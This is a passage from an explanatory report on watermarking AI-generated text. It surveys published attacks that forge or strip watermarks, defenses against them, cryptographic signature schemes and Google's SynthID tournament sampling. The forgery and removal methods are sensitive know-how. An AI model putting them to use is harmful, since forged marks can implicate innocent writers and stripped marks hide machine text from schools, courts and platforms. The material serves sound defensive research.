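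After recovering half of the secret order, the group forged 50-token texts on four open models. The forgeries passed detection with a median p-value of 0.0001, the same as for genuinely marked text, but their quality was worse. Perplexity, which measures how hard a text is for another language model to predict, was 5.1 for ordinary output from Llama-3.1-8B, 16.3 for marked output and 26.5 for the forgeries.

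The attack assumes much more access than the $42 theft. The model has to return the probabilities of its most likely tokens, the attacker has to see the detector's p-values, and the provider has to reuse one token order and one list of numbers. The number of queries needed is also unclear, because Reynolds and colleagues mention fewer than 100 in one place and tens of thousands in another. Sorting 50,000 tokens by comparing pairs takes roughly 700,000 comparisons, so even the larger figure looks too low for a full reconstruction.

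### Training a student to write with the mark

A forger can also skip the counting and train a model on marked text. The model learns to predict the next token, and because green tokens are unusually common in marked text, it learns to use them more often. Its own output then carries the mark, although nobody has given it a key or a list. Chenchen Gu and colleagues demonstrated this in 2024, and *Discovering Spoofing Attempts on Language Model Watermarks* (Gloaguen, Jovanović and colleagues, 2024) calls the method distillation.

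Distillation works on more schemes than counting does, including Aaronson's rule, because the student can learn any preference that recurs in the training text. But it needs far more text. Gloaguen and colleagues trained the student on 640,000 marked samples of 256 tokens, or about 164 million tokens, while the counting attack used at most 24 million. The student still could not reliably forge a green-list mark with a window of three. Carmona and colleagues report that Gu's group also found marks with long contexts much harder for a student to learn.

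Newer versions aim to make this kind of forgery more practical. *DITTO* (2025) uses a student model that has learned the mark to forge both green-list and SynthID marks, and reports that the forger can strengthen the mark without a visible loss of quality. *RLSpoofer* (2026) instead uses reinforcement learning, without access to the detector, to train a model on pairs of human passages and marked rewrites of them. It rewards the model for keeping the meaning while moving toward the marked style.

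A developer can produce a student like this without meaning to forge anything. *Can LLM Watermarks Robustly Prevent Unauthorized Knowledge Distillation?* (2025) studies watermarks as a way for providers to detect models trained on their output. In one test with SynthID's method, the student's output had a median p-value of about 10⁻⁶³, compared with 0.38 for unmarked text. Paraphrasing the training text in a way that targeted the mark raised the student's median back up to 0.18.

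A p-value of 10⁻⁶³ over 20,000 tokens corresponds to a z-score of about 17. A 200-token post with the same density of evidence would score only about 1.7, and a text would need more than 1,100 tokens to reach a threshold of 4. The watermark can therefore be unmistakable in the student's collected output but too faint in a single short post for that post to pass as the provider's or incriminate anyone.

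### Stealing with better guesses

The 2024 counting attack combined its evidence in the same way for every word. *Beyond A Fixed Seal* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, Findings of the ACL, 2026) replaced this with an adaptive method. The attacker doesn't know which of the preceding tokens determine the list, so it builds a table of ratios for each possible combination, or eight tables (2³) for three preceding tokens. At each step, it picks the table that best fits the marked text it has seen and the candidate words from its own model.

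Zhang and colleagues gave both methods the same 10,000 marked texts and had Qwen2.5-7B write 200-token forgeries. The table shows the range of results across two marked models and two prompt sets. "Unbiased" is a scheme that changes the probabilities at each step but leaves them the same on average over all keys. The detector's false-positive rate was 1%, so a forgery rate of 1% would be no better than chance.

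| Mark | Forged, 2024 method | Forged, adaptive method | AUC after DIPPER alone | AUC after DIPPER with adaptive stealing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Green list | 6–19% | 36–48% | 0.75–0.80 | 0.37–0.50 |
| SynthID | 2–4% | 4–13% | 0.67–0.76 | 0.44–0.55 |
| Unbiased | 5–9% | 18–20% | 0.68–0.70 | 0.47–0.51 |

These forgery rates are far below the 80% reported in 2024, at least partly because the texts were less than half as long and the attacker had a third as many samples. Against the green-list mark, the adaptive method needed only 2,000 marked texts to match what the older method achieved with 10,000.

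Stealing SynthID's secret rule made removal almost complete but rarely produced a convincing forgery. On average, unmarked text scores about 0.5 on SynthID's detector, and genuinely marked text scored 0.57 to 0.58. The forgeries scored 0.504 to 0.507, less than a tenth of the way from the unmarked score to the marked one. In the removal attack, the paraphraser DIPPER alone had already lowered marked texts to between 0.505 and 0.508, and using the stolen rule lowered them by another 0.006 or 0.007. The stolen rule therefore shifted scores by a similar small amount in both attacks, which was enough to remove what remained of the mark after paraphrasing but usually too little to make unmarked text pass as marked.

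Carmona and colleagues also found SynthID hard to forge by counting, with only 6% of their forgeries succeeding on OPT-1.3B. *DITTO* succeeded with a trained student model, which suggests that these low rates reflect the limits of counting rather than a general immunity to forgery. All of these tests used research models, so none measured the forgery rate for Gemini or Claude.

Zhang and colleagues' experiments also show how much an attacker gains from knowing the design. They tested green-list marks with windows of one, two and three tokens in which only the token furthest back determined the list. A forger who used the right table reached an AUC of at least 0.99 in all three cases, while one who had to guess reached between 0.86 and 0.91. The three-token window gave almost no protection against an informed forger because only one of its tokens affected the list.

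### The traces of a learned rule

A forger who learns the rule from examples learns some parts better than others. The provider's software can compute the green list for any phrase, rare or common. The forger has seen common phrases many times but may never have seen a rare one, and so has to guess its green list. Forged text therefore tends to have a higher share of green-list words in familiar phrases than in unfamiliar ones. The ETH Zurich group that published the 2024 rule-stealing attack used this difference to tell forged marks from real ones.

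Gloaguen and colleagues turned this into a test for the provider, who holds the key. For each token, they record whether it is green and how often the token and its context appear together in a large collection of web text. They then calculate S, the correlation between these two values, and expect it to be higher in a forgery.

In genuine text, the correlation is not zero but slightly negative. Familiar phrases often leave the model only one sensible next word, and that word is green only by chance. The size of the effect varies with the text, so the provider needs a fair comparison. It gives the first 25 tokens of the suspect text to its own model, has the model write a marked continuation and calculates the correlation S′ there. The test statistic is

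Z = (S − S′) / √(1/T + 1/T′)

where T is the length of the suspect text without the opening and T′ is the length of the continuation. If both have 500 tokens, a difference of 0.1 between the correlations gives a Z of about 1.6. With 2,000 tokens each, the same difference gives about 3.2. A two-sided test with a 1% rate of false alarms requires about 2.6, so the length of the text decides whether the provider can call it a forgery.

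The table below shows the share of forgeries that the test detected when it wrongly flagged about 1% of genuine texts as forged. "Stealing" is the 2024 counting attack.

| Forgery method and context window | 500 tokens | 1,000 tokens | 2,000 tokens | 3,000 tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stealing, 1 token | 62% | 93% | 100% | 100% |
| Stealing, 2 tokens | 16% | 37% | 73% | 91% |
| Stealing, 3 tokens | 47% | 85% | 99% | 100% |
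| Distillation, 1 token | 48% | 86% | 100% | 100% |
| Distillation, 2 tokens | 57% | 91% | 100% | 100% |

In a smaller experiment with different prompts, the test caught between 3% and 25% of 200-token forgeries. A single forged post or product review would therefore usually go undetected. A provider could combine fifteen 200-token posts to reach the 3,000 tokens it needs, but only if it knows that one forger wrote them all.

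The traces were hard to remove. Giving the distilled student nine times as much training text lowered the detection rate only from 94% to 87%, on texts of 1,000 tokens with a false-alarm rate of 0.1%. Using the same language model as the provider didn't help the forger much either. The test also caught 90% of forgeries of Aaronson's mark at 500 tokens, although the false-alarm rate there was closer to 2% than the intended 1%. When Gloaguen and colleagues edited marked texts by mixing in human writing (up to 20%) or paraphrasing with DIPPER, the rate at which the test wrongly flagged them as forgeries stayed within its limit.

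The test does not cover several kinds of forgery. A piggyback forgery consists mostly of tokens that the provider's model chose, so it lacks the traces left by a forger's incomplete knowledge of the rule. Those traces are also missing when the key leaks, or when a forger reconstructs the secret numbers, as Reynolds and colleagues tried to do. Unigram is another exception, because a forger can learn its single list completely. The test also does not cover forgers who consult the marked model or the detector at every step. Gloaguen and colleagues do not prove that the test will catch future methods, and they expect that a forger who learns the rule adaptively might avoid leaving such traces. The 2026 adaptive attack still learns from a fixed collection of texts, so it should learn common phrases better than rare ones, though this is only a prediction.

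The test makes large-scale forgery riskier but gives limited help to someone accused over one short text. Only the provider can run it, because it requires both the key and the model.

### Several tokens that can each support the mark

Another response is to design a mark that is hard for attackers to learn and survives paraphrasing. SEEK, which Shen, Huang and Wan presented at NeurIPS 2025, attempts this with a long window in which several tokens can each support detection.

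An idealized calculation shows how much this redundancy helps. When an editor replaces one token in five at random, a position keeps its color 33% of the time with an ordinary window of four tokens and 64% with a window of one. If a position keeps its color whenever its own token and at least one of the two tokens in its window are unchanged, the figure rises to 0.8 × (1 − 0.2²), or 77%, close to the 80% of a fixed list.

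A token that can support the mark by itself may also be enough to reveal the rule. Forgers broke SelfHash, which also had a long window, by studying one influential token at a time. SEEK's large reported gains in forgery resistance suggest that it mostly avoids this problem, at least against the statistical attacks in its tests. The adaptive method of 2026 is a natural next test for SEEK because it searches for the parts of the window that matter.

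### A mark that follows grammar

KeyedLex, the grammar-based watermark that Carmona and colleagues introduced in November 2026, sets each sentence's green list according to the mix of word classes in the previous sentence. A program labels each word in that previous sentence with one of thirteen classes and calculates each class's share. "The cat sat on the mat" is one third determiners, one third nouns, one sixth verbs and one sixth prepositions. "The dog lay on the rug" has the same mix, so a sentence that follows either one gets the same green list. "We think it will help" is mostly pronouns and verbs, so it leads to a different list.

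Before marking any text, the designers sort a large sample of sentences into a few groups with similar profiles and use a secret seed to give each group its own green list. Everything except the seed can be public. Replacing words with synonyms usually leaves their classes unchanged, so the next sentence still has the same green list.

The detector tries every list on every sentence. For a sentence of n tokens, g of which are on a given list, it calculates

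λ = g ln(p₁/γ) + (n − g) ln((1 − p₁)/(1 − γ))

where γ is the share of green tokens expected by chance and p₁ is the share expected if the model used that list. Suppose γ is 0.5 and p₁ is 0.75. A sentence with 15 green tokens out of 20 gets a λ of about 2.6, and one with 10 gets about −2.9. The detector then combines the results for all the lists, giving most weight to the list that the previous sentence's grammar points to. If the right list has a weight of 0.9, the first sentence scores about 2.5. If an edit has changed the grammar and left the right list with a weight of only 0.1, the sentence still scores about 0.3, well above what chance would produce. Finally, the detector drops the lowest-scoring sentences, which an attacker is most likely to have altered, and adds up the rest.

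Carmona and colleagues judged each mark by its worse result, assuming that an attacker who has read the published design will choose whichever attack works better against it. By this standard, marks that resisted paraphrasing failed because forgeries succeeded most of the time, and marks like SynthID's failed because paraphrasing destroyed most of the signal. The best of the eight existing marks they compared lost about two thirds of its signal. KeyedLex lost about half, and since that was its worse result, forgeries succeeded no more than about half the time. Its text was also less awkward, as measured by perplexity, than text marked with the ordinary green list or Unigram.

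This is an improvement, but a mark that loses half its signal under a suitable attack is still fragile, and a school or court could hardly rely on a mark if forgers succeed in anything close to half of their attempts. The comparison covered eight marks but not SEEK, so it doesn't show which of the two designs is better.

The design also has weaknesses. It uses only four lists, and because the sentence groups are public, an attacker can sort marked sentences by group and count the words in each. If the groups were equally common, the 24 million tokens of the 2024 theft would provide about six million for each list. The detector's tolerance may also help a forger, who could learn one list well, use it for every sentence, and still get some credit when the grammar called for another list. The model leaves the first sentence of each answer unmarked, so the detector has only one sentence to check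 in a two-sentence reply.

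## Keys and detectors: what must stay secret

Everything about KeyedLex can be public except one secret seed, and most watermark designers aim for a similar division. A provider could disclose the marking algorithm, the key, or the detector's results for texts that people submit. Publishing the algorithm usually adds little risk, but publishing the key of an ordinary watermark lets anyone forge it. The risk from releasing the detector's results depends on how detailed they are.

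### Publishing the algorithm

Arabi, Weinberger and colleagues (2026), in *TANGO*, assume, as cryptographers usually do, that an attacker knows the marking method and every setting but not the key. A method is hard to keep secret because many people have to build, run and study it, whereas a key is a single number that a provider can guard and replace. According to 樊 (2026), in *AI写的字，开始自带“暗号”*, OpenAI plans to release the algorithm behind its textGrain watermark as open source but gives only approved researchers and institutions access to the detector.

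A published design does help attackers somewhat, because it shows them what to count. TANGO marks the output of diffusion language models, which fill in the words of a passage in no fixed order. An ordinary green list depends on the preceding words, which may not exist yet when the model chooses a token. A single fixed list would work, but attackers can easily learn it by counting tokens. TANGO instead sorts the vocabulary into color classes and favors a color that depends on a nearby token. When Arabi and colleagues tried to forge this mark by counting single tokens, every attempt failed. An attacker who knows the design can count pairs of tokens instead, but these forgeries always succeeded less often than forgeries of the fixed list.

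### Why anyone who can check can also forge

Both the green-list scheme and Aaronson's use the same key to mark text and to check it. If a provider gave its key to 500 schools so that they could check essays, any of those schools could put the mark on an essay that a student had written without AI. Anyone who stole the key from a school's computers could do the same, and the forged mark wouldn't show who had made it.

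The provider can avoid this by keeping the key secret and checking texts itself, but *Publicly-Detectable Watermarking for Language Models* (Fairoze, Garg and colleagues, 2023) gives two objections. Someone who wants to know whether a model wrote a summary of their medical record may not want to send that summary to the provider. And if a court has to decide whether a company's model produced a harmful text, only that company could run the test. Independent detection firms can't run it either. Anthropic notes that firms such as Pangram don't have its key, so they look for telltale phrasing instead.

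A leaked key is also harder to replace than a leaked password, because texts that the model wrote before the leak still carry the old mark. The provider needs the old key to detect those texts, but as long as it keeps using that key, its detector will also accept forgeries.

### What the detector's answers reveal

A provider can keep the key on its own server and let people submit texts for checking. Pang and colleagues tested how an attacker could use the scores such a service might return. Their attacker builds a text one token at a time, submits versions with different candidate tokens, and uses the scores to choose among them. To remove a watermark, the attacker favors candidates that lower the score. To forge one, the attacker takes candidates from a local model and favors those that raise the score.

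The removal attack assumes that the marked model's interface returns its five most likely tokens at each position. If half the vocabulary is green, the chance that all five are green is 1 in 32, so the attacker nearly always has a red alternative that still reads well. On Llama-2-7B, removal succeeded for 96% to 100% of texts, depending on the mark, and forgery for 85% to 98%. Forgery took about three queries per token, or roughly 600 for a 200-token text. The forger didn't need to collect any marked text first, unlike the attackers who bought 30,000 responses to learn the rule.

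Pang and colleagues did not test a detector that answers only yes or no. In *Could LLM Watermark Detection be Public?*, Milis, Sander and colleagues (2026) compared several levels of access to the detector. They had Qwen2.5-7B answer 1,000 open-ended questions in about 360 tokens each, and set the detector's false-positive rate to 1 in 1,000. The forger started from human answers to similar questions. The attacker either had another model rephrase the text or replaced up to 10% of its words.

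| Mark and attack | No detector | Yes or no | A score for every token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Green list, removal by rephrasing | 90.1% | 96.1% | 100.0% |
| Green list, removal by word changes | 8.6% | 10.7% | 15.9% |
| Green list, forgery by rephrasing | 0.4% | 1.1% | 78.6% |
| Green list, forgery by word changes | 0.1% | 0.5% | 1.3% |
| Aaronson's rule, removal by rephrasing | 70.4% | 81.4% | 99.9% |
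| Aaronson's rule, removal by word changes | 1.5% | 1.6% | 72.2% |
| Aaronson's rule, forgery by rephrasing | 0.0% | 0.6% | 20.8% |
| Aaronson's rule, forgery by word changes | 0.2% | 0.3% | 56.3% |

Forgery was practical when the detector returned a score for each token, but its success rate was close to chance when the detector answered only yes or no. A single p-value for the whole text is nearly as useful to an attacker as token scores, because the attacker can compare the p-values with and without a given token. This explains why Pang and colleagues' forgeries worked so well.

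A detector's yes-or-no answers give a forger little guidance because ordinary text is far below the threshold. If 100 of a text's 200 tokens are green, the forger has to turn 29 more green before the score passes 4, and until then every answer is no. The answers help more with removal, because the attacker can stop rephrasing once the detector answers no. With access to a detector, rephrasing succeeded 6 to 11 percentage points more often and changed the text less.

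Yes-or-no answers can still leak information near the threshold, where replacing one token can change the answer and so reveal something about that token's color. The forgery tests began with unmarked text, so they don't show how much a patient attacker could learn from a marked text that barely passes. Milis and colleagues suggest limiting queries and answering at random when a score is close to the threshold, but they did not test either measure.

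### Adding noise to the answers

Pang and colleagues propose adding random noise to the detector's score, an idea from differential privacy, which protects individual records in published statistics. With a context window of one token and half the vocabulary green, replacing one token changes the score of a 200-token text by at most 2/√50, or about 0.28. If the noise is several times larger than that, the attacker can't tell whether a particular replacement helped.

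An attacker might submit the same text many times and average the results to cancel out the noise. To prevent this, the detector computes the noise from the text and a secret key, so the same text always gets the same noise. At the best setting, no forgeries of the green-list mark succeeded, and the detector's accuracy dropped only from 98.2% to 97.2%.

Despite that small loss of accuracy, the noise may cause many more innocent writers to be falsely flagged. The best setting multiplied the noise scale by four, which suggests a standard deviation of about 1.1 in this example. Unmarked scores would then have a standard deviation of about 1.5 instead of 1. At a threshold of 4, the false-positive rate would rise from about 3 in 100,000 to about 4 in 1,000. The provider could restore the old rate by raising the threshold to about 6, but a 200-token text would then need 143 green tokens to be flagged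 instead of 129.

Noise is also less effective against removal. Even an attacker who learns nothing from the scores weakens the mark by replacing many of the model's tokens with other likely ones. A forger could try to overcome the noise by changing several tokens at once, which moves the score further, but Pang and colleagues expect this to take many more queries. They recommend combining noise with query limits and identity checks, so that one person can't spread an attack over many accounts.

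### Publishing half of the mark

Milis and colleagues propose giving the public a detector for only half of the watermark signal. For each token, the generating software randomly picks a public or a private key. Anyone can test for the public key's pattern, while the provider tests for both patterns together.

In genuine text, the public and private patterns should be about equally strong. Someone who uses the public detector to guide an attack will change the public pattern more than the private one, so the provider also tests for an imbalance. It calculates the difference between the public and private scores, then repeats the calculation 50,000 times, swapping the two scores at randomly chosen tokens each time. If almost none of these random versions gives a difference as large as the original, the provider concludes that someone has tampered with the text.

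This caught most forgers who ignored the private pattern but was less effective against those who planned for it. In the strongest test, the forger could see every public token score, changed about 20% of the words, and stopped before the imbalance became too obvious. The public detector accepted 99.9% of these forgeries. The provider's combined test accepted 69.8%, and 44.7% also passed the imbalance test. When the forger saw only yes-or-no answers, careful attacks did about as well as attacks that used no detector.

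Milis and colleagues conclude that publishing half the mark creates a "real but bounded" liability. That bound is reassuring only for the provider, because a newspaper or school relying on the public detector would have accepted nearly every forgery in that test. To clear someone of a false accusation, the newspaper or school would still have to ask the provider, which may have an interest in the answer. If the public detector runs on the provider's server and returns only yes or no, forgery becomes much harder, but people once again have to send their texts to the provider.

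Splitting the signal between two keys also weakens each half, which makes the mark easier to remove. Attackers without access to a detector removed Aaronson's mark from 70.4% of texts by rephrasing them when the provider used one key, and from 82.0% when it used two. Random word changes to a tenth of the text removed the green-list mark 8.6% of the time with one key and 34.4% with two.

### Using several keys

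Providers can also use several secret keys to make their rules harder to steal. If the software picks a key at random for each response, an attacker's sample mixes text from several green lists, which makes the preferences of any one list harder to identify. Pang and colleagues tested this with an attacker who had 2.2 million tokens of green-list watermarked text. Forgery succeeded 91% of the time against one key, 13% against three, and almost never against more than seven.

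Jovanović and colleagues got a much less encouraging result: their attack succeeded around 70% of the time against four keys. But their attacker had up to 24 million tokens, or about 6 million per key, compared with about 0.7 million per key in the three-key test by Pang and colleagues. Extra keys therefore seem to make stealing the rule more expensive without preventing it. The larger sample cost $42, and a determined forger could afford several times that.

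Using several keys also makes a new removal attack possible. For each token, the attacker queries the model many times, so that different keys influence the answers, and then chooses a token according to how often each one appeared. Because each key biases the output toward different tokens, the biases tend to cancel out, and the frequencies approach the unmarked model's probabilities. The text therefore loses little quality.

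A simplified calculation shows how quickly the mark fades. Suppose 75% of the tokens in a response are green under the key that produced it, and 50% are green under any other key. If the attacker mixes n keys evenly, the share that is green under any one of them is

0.5 + 0.25/n

For 200 tokens, this gives an average z-score of 7.1 with one key, 2.4 with three and 1.0 with seven. In the experiments, removal succeeded 36% of the time with three keys and more than 97% with over seven. No number of keys in these tests stopped both attacks.

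A provider could instead use one key at a time and replace it every month. An attacker who repeated a prompt in one afternoon would encounter only one key, and a thief would have to collect new text each month. But people will want to check older texts, so the detector has to keep trying the old keys. A forger who has stolen an old key can keep using it and claim that the text dates from the month when that key was in use.

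Trying many keys also produces more false positives. If each of K keys wrongly flags a fraction α of unmarked texts, and these errors are independent, the chance that at least one key flags a given text is

1 − (1 − α)^K

With 100 keys and a false-positive rate of 0.01% each, the overall false-positive rate is about 1%. A provider that changed its key every month would have 100 keys after a little over eight years. To bring the overall rate back to 0.01%, each key could flag only about one unmarked text in a million. The threshold would rise from 3.7 to about 4.75, and a 200-token text would need 134 green tokens instead of 127. If the checker knew when the text was written, the detector could try fewer keys, and the threshold would not have to rise as much.

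Milis and colleagues describe a 2025 proposal by Aremu and colleagues that uses several keys to expose forgers. Genuine text should match only one of the provider's keys, but a forger who learned from a large mixed sample would tend to produce text that partly matched several.

### Marks that nobody can learn from the text

Unbiased watermarks, which preserve the model's probabilities only on average over all keys, can still reveal their rule. In an example that 樊 reports from an interview with textGrain's lead author, a model is equally likely to call the weather "warm" or "cold". Half the keys raise the probability of "warm" to 70%, and the other half lower it to 30%. The average is still 50%, but a provider that uses a single key applies the same bias every time. If that key favors "warm" and the same context comes up 100 times, the word will appear about 70 times instead of 50, a difference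 of four standard deviations.

Christ, Gunn and Zamir set a stricter standard in *Undetectable Watermarks for Language Models* (2023). They call a mark undetectable if no one without the key can distinguish the marked model from the original by any practical computation, even after asking it many questions of their choice. Their scheme writes each token as a string of bits and has the model choose one bit at a time:

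1. The model writes normally until its text is so unpredictable that another response is very unlikely to begin in the same way.
2. The software combines this opening with the key to produce a pseudorandom number between 0 and 1 for each later bit.
3. If the model gives a 1 the probability p, the software writes a 1 when the pseudorandom number is at most p, and a 0 otherwise.
4. The detector tries each possible opening and tests whether the bits after it fit the pseudorandom numbers better than chance would allow.

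The green-list scheme produces the same list whenever the same few tokens of context recur. Here the long opening almost never repeats, so the software keeps producing new numbers. If no opening is more likely than 2^−λ (λ bits of min-entropy), two responses share an opening with probability at most 2^−λ. For λ = 16 that is 1 in 65,536, and for λ = 128 it is negligible.

This prevents theft by counting, because any practical count that differed between marked and unmarked text would let an observer tell them apart, which contradicts the definition. It doesn't protect against piggyback forgery or a leaked key. Under the definition, the attacker has access to the model but not to the detector, so there is also no guarantee that the detector's answers are safe to publish.

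The scheme needs enough entropy for the opening and more for the bits that follow. To guarantee detection of an output L bits long, the output's total entropy must be roughly proportional to λ√L, because the signal has to exceed the random variation in the detector's score, which grows with √L. If the entropy per bit halves, the text must be four times as long, as with Aaronson's scheme.

Edits are a more serious weakness. Changing the opening makes the detector compute the wrong numbers for everything that follows, and adding or deleting a token later shifts the remaining bits so they no longer line up with their numbers. A fuller version of the scheme periodically starts again with a new opening, so the detector can still find the mark in a long enough unedited stretch.

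Fairoze and colleagues ran the simpler version on Mistral 7B, a capable open model at the time. Detecting the watermark took between 10 and 10,000 seconds, partly because detection time grows with the square of the text's length.

### Signatures that anyone can check

A digital signature solves the problem of shared keys for ordinary documents. The author signs with a private key, and anyone can check the signature with a matching public key that is useless for signing. Fairoze and colleagues showed how to hide such a signature in a model's choice of words:

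1. The model writes a short block of text normally.
2. The software computes a hash of the block, which is a fixed-length string of bits that changes unpredictably if the block changes. It signs the hash with the private key.
3. It adds an error-correcting code and disguises the resulting bits so that they look random.
4. The model writes the next block repeatedly until the hash of that block matches the next one or two bits of the signature. It does the same for each later block.
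5. The checker recomputes the hashes, reads off the signature and verifies it with the public key.

When each block carries two bits, the model needs four attempts per block on average. Retrying doesn't work for blocks that offer too little choice. After "The largest carnivore of the Cretaceous period was the Tyrannosaurus", almost any model will write "Rex", whatever that word's hash is. The software can accept wrong bits in such places, and the error-correcting code repairs them if there are only a few.

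The code does little against later edits. Each hash depends on the earlier blocks, so changing one character in the text that carries a signature scrambles all the bits after it. A long text can contain several signatures, and the proof guarantees detection if the text still contains an unedited stretch twice as long as one signature. In the experiments, one signature took about 1,000 tokens with blocks of 16 characters and about 2,000 with blocks of 32. The guarantee therefore requires about 2,000 to 4,000 consecutive unedited tokens, far more than most chatbot answers contain.

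Protection against forgery also depends on block size. The proof shows only that an accepted text must share a block-length stretch with genuine output, which could be as little as 16 characters with the tested settings. The signature covers the opening block, while the later text affects detection only through its hashes, which anyone with the public key can compute. A longer signed block would give a stronger guarantee but require more text.

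Fairoze and colleagues tested the scheme mainly on Mistral 7B and printed a few examples from Llama 2 models with 13 and 70 billion parameters. Checking a text took about a hundredth of a second. GPT-4 Turbo gave watermarked and unwatermarked text similar average quality scores, between 27 and 40 out of 100. The scores varied so much within each group that the test could have missed a modest loss of quality.

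### Codes and signatures that survive edits

Christ and Gunn introduced pseudorandom codes in 2024 to help watermarks survive edits. An error-correcting code adds redundancy to a message so that a receiver can recover it after some of the bits change. Ordinary codes have visible patterns, which would change the model's writing, but the strings of a pseudorandom code look random to anyone without the key. The generating software can use one of these strings in place of the random numbers that settle the model's choices. The output tends to follow the string wherever the model has a real choice, and the decoder treats mismatches elsewhere like any other error.

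These codes rely on a problem called learning parity with noise. Someone picks a secret string of bits and publishes many random selections of its positions, along with whether the bits in each selection add up to an odd or even number. Some of these answers are deliberately wrong. Without the errors, anyone could find the secret with simple algebra, but no one knows an efficient way to find it when the errors are included. If the problem is hard enough, the codes can survive changes to a fixed share of the bits. As Lin and colleagues explain, the original proof covers only errors that don't depend on the key. An attacker who has studied earlier outputs could in principle choose more damaging errors, which a later version by Alrabiah and colleagues also covers.

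Finding a mark that has survived edits still requires the secret decoding key. Christ and Gunn add a signature that anyone can verify, but it breaks when someone edits the text. In 2026, Lin and colleagues designed a signature that tolerates small edits by using a property-preserving hash, a short digest that lets a checker determine whether another text is close to the original. The provider signs the digest of one block of text and hides both the digest and the signature in the next block. The checker recovers them, verifies the signature and uses the digest to test whether the preceding block is close enough to the original.

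The robust signature needs only standard hash functions and digital signatures. The method that hides it in the text is the weaker part. Alrabiah and colleagues' codes can let the mark survive substitutions in a fixed share of each block, but the checker needs a secret key. Anyone can check a mark hidden with Fairoze and colleagues' method, but the share of substitutions it can survive shrinks toward zero as the blocks get longer. Neither version guarantees detection after insertions or deletions.

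| Mark | Key for checking | Main assumption | Edits it can survive | Text needed | Test on a language model |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Undetectable mark | Secret | Secure pseudorandom functions | Edits outside an intact, high-entropy stretch | Entropy of order λ√L | Mistral 7B |
| Embedded signature | Public | Secure signatures and hashes that behave randomly | Edits outside an intact stretch | About 1,000–2,000 tokens per signature | Mistral 7B, with examples up to 70B |
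| Pseudorandom code | Secret for the robust mark | Learning parity with noise is hard | A fixed share of changed bits | No practical figure | None, theory only |
| Robust signature, secret version | Secret | As above, plus secure hashes and signatures | A fixed share of substitutions in each block | At least two blocks, no practical figure | None, theory only |
| Robust signature, public version | Public | Secure signatures and hashes that behave randomly | A shrinking share of substitutions in each block | At least two blocks, no practical figure | None, theory only |

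A robust signature would probably need more text than Fairoze and colleagues' signature, because the digest grows in proportion to the length of the block. Milis and colleagues conclude that no cryptographic scheme is yet robust, fast and publicly verifiable at once. *DHMark* (2026) presents a newer public-key design that also makes the model rewrite passages until they fit a hidden pattern. It likewise points to a gap between cryptographic proof of origin and resistance to edits.

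Brimhall, Eldridge and colleagues (2026) avoid the need for one public key by involving the examiner before the model writes anything. A teacher, for example, could hide a message to the chatbot's provider in an assignment that a student may paste into the chatbot. The message would let the teacher and the provider agree on a key, which the provider would use to mark the answer. The teacher could then check the essays without holding a key that works on everyone else's text. This depends on the student pasting the assignment with the hidden message intact, and it doesn't help someone who finds an anonymous post online.

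### Models that run on other people's computers

These ways of protecting a key assume that the provider controls the software that generates the text. Developers of open-weight models publish the trained parameters, and users run the models on their own computers. Like most watermarks, textGrain changes only how the software draws tokens and doesn't depend on the model's training, as 樊 reports. A user who runs the software can leave out such a watermark, just as they can change the sampling temperature.

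If the developer supplies software that includes the key, users can extract the key and put the mark on any text. Public-key signatures don't avoid this, because the private key has to be available wherever the marked text is generated. The developer could keep that key on a server and sign text on request, but users who wanted unmarked text would not send the request.

A developer could instead train the model to prefer certain tokens, so that the mark is part of the parameters. The distillation experiments show that a model can learn to write this way. Users could no longer remove the mark by changing one line of software, though they could try to weaken it with further training. But forgers could run the model themselves and have it write false or harmful text with a genuine mark, without stealing anything. The mark could show at most that some copy of the model, or a model trained on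 its output, was involved, not that the developer's own service had produced the text.

Open-weight models also limit how much secrecy can protect companies that keep their models private. Diaa and colleagues trained open models as paraphrasers without the provider's key or detector.

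## Watermarks in use: Gemini, Claude and the tools built against them

Google has watermarked text from its Gemini chatbot since 2024. Anthropic announced a watermark for Claude in August 2026, and OpenAI announced one for ChatGPT that October. Google published the method behind both the Gemini and Claude watermarks, so outsiders know a good deal about how those two work. They know much less about how often any of the three watermarks fail, because the companies keep their keys secret and control who can use their detectors.

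### The tournament behind Gemini's mark

Google DeepMind calls its method SynthID-Text. Like Aaronson's rule, it leaves the model alone and changes only how the software draws each token. Dathathri, See and colleagues (2024), in *Scalable watermarking for identifying large language model outputs*, describe the draw as a knockout tournament. A version with three rounds works like this:

1. The software combines the last four tokens with the key to produce a seed.
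2. The seed gives every token in the vocabulary a value of 0 or 1 for each round.
3. The software draws eight candidates according to the model's probabilities. A likely token can appear several times.
4. It pairs the candidates at random. In each pair, the token with the higher value for that round goes through, and a coin toss settles ties.
5. The four winners meet in new pairs in the second round, and the last two meet in the third. The final winner becomes the next token.

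Take the sentence "The weather today was cold and" again. Suppose the eight candidates are three copies of "overcast", three of "grey", one of "windy" and one of "damp", and the seed assigns these values:

| Token | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| overcast | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| grey | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| windy | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| damp | 0 | 1 | 0 |

In the first round, "grey" beats "overcast" in one pair and "damp" in another. Two copies of "overcast" meet, so one goes through, and "windy" wins a coin toss against the third "grey". In the second round, "overcast" and "windy" each beat a "grey". "Overcast" then wins the final because its third value is 1 and the third value of "windy" is 0.

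The winner's three values average 0.67, while a token chosen without the key would average 0.5. The detector looks for this difference. It recomputes the values for each token in the text and takes the mean over all T tokens and all m rounds:

Score = (1/mT) Σ_t Σ_ℓ g_ℓ(x_t, r_t)

Here g_ℓ(x_t, r_t) is the value that token x_t received in round ℓ from the seed r_t.

A single round shows why readers don't notice anything. If the tokens with value 1 have a combined probability of q, a token with probability p ends the round with probability

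p(2 − q) if its value is 1, and p(1 − q) if its value is 0

When two tokens are equally likely and only one has the value 1, its probability rises from 50% to 75%. Other seeds favor the other token by the same amount, so each token's probability still averages 50% over all seeds. Matches between more than two candidates would strengthen the watermark but distort the model's probabilities, and Google chose pairs for Gemini.

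Each round leaves less choice for the next. With two equally likely tokens, the first-round values of the chosen tokens average 0.625 and the second-round values about 0.609, because the first round has often made one token more likely than the other. Dathathri and colleagues generally used 30 rounds in their experiments. Drawing 2³⁰ candidates, more than a billion, would be too slow, but the software can instead apply the formula above to the whole vocabulary once per round. On a model with seven billion parameters, 30 rounds raised the time per token from 15.527 to 15.615 milliseconds, or 0.57%.

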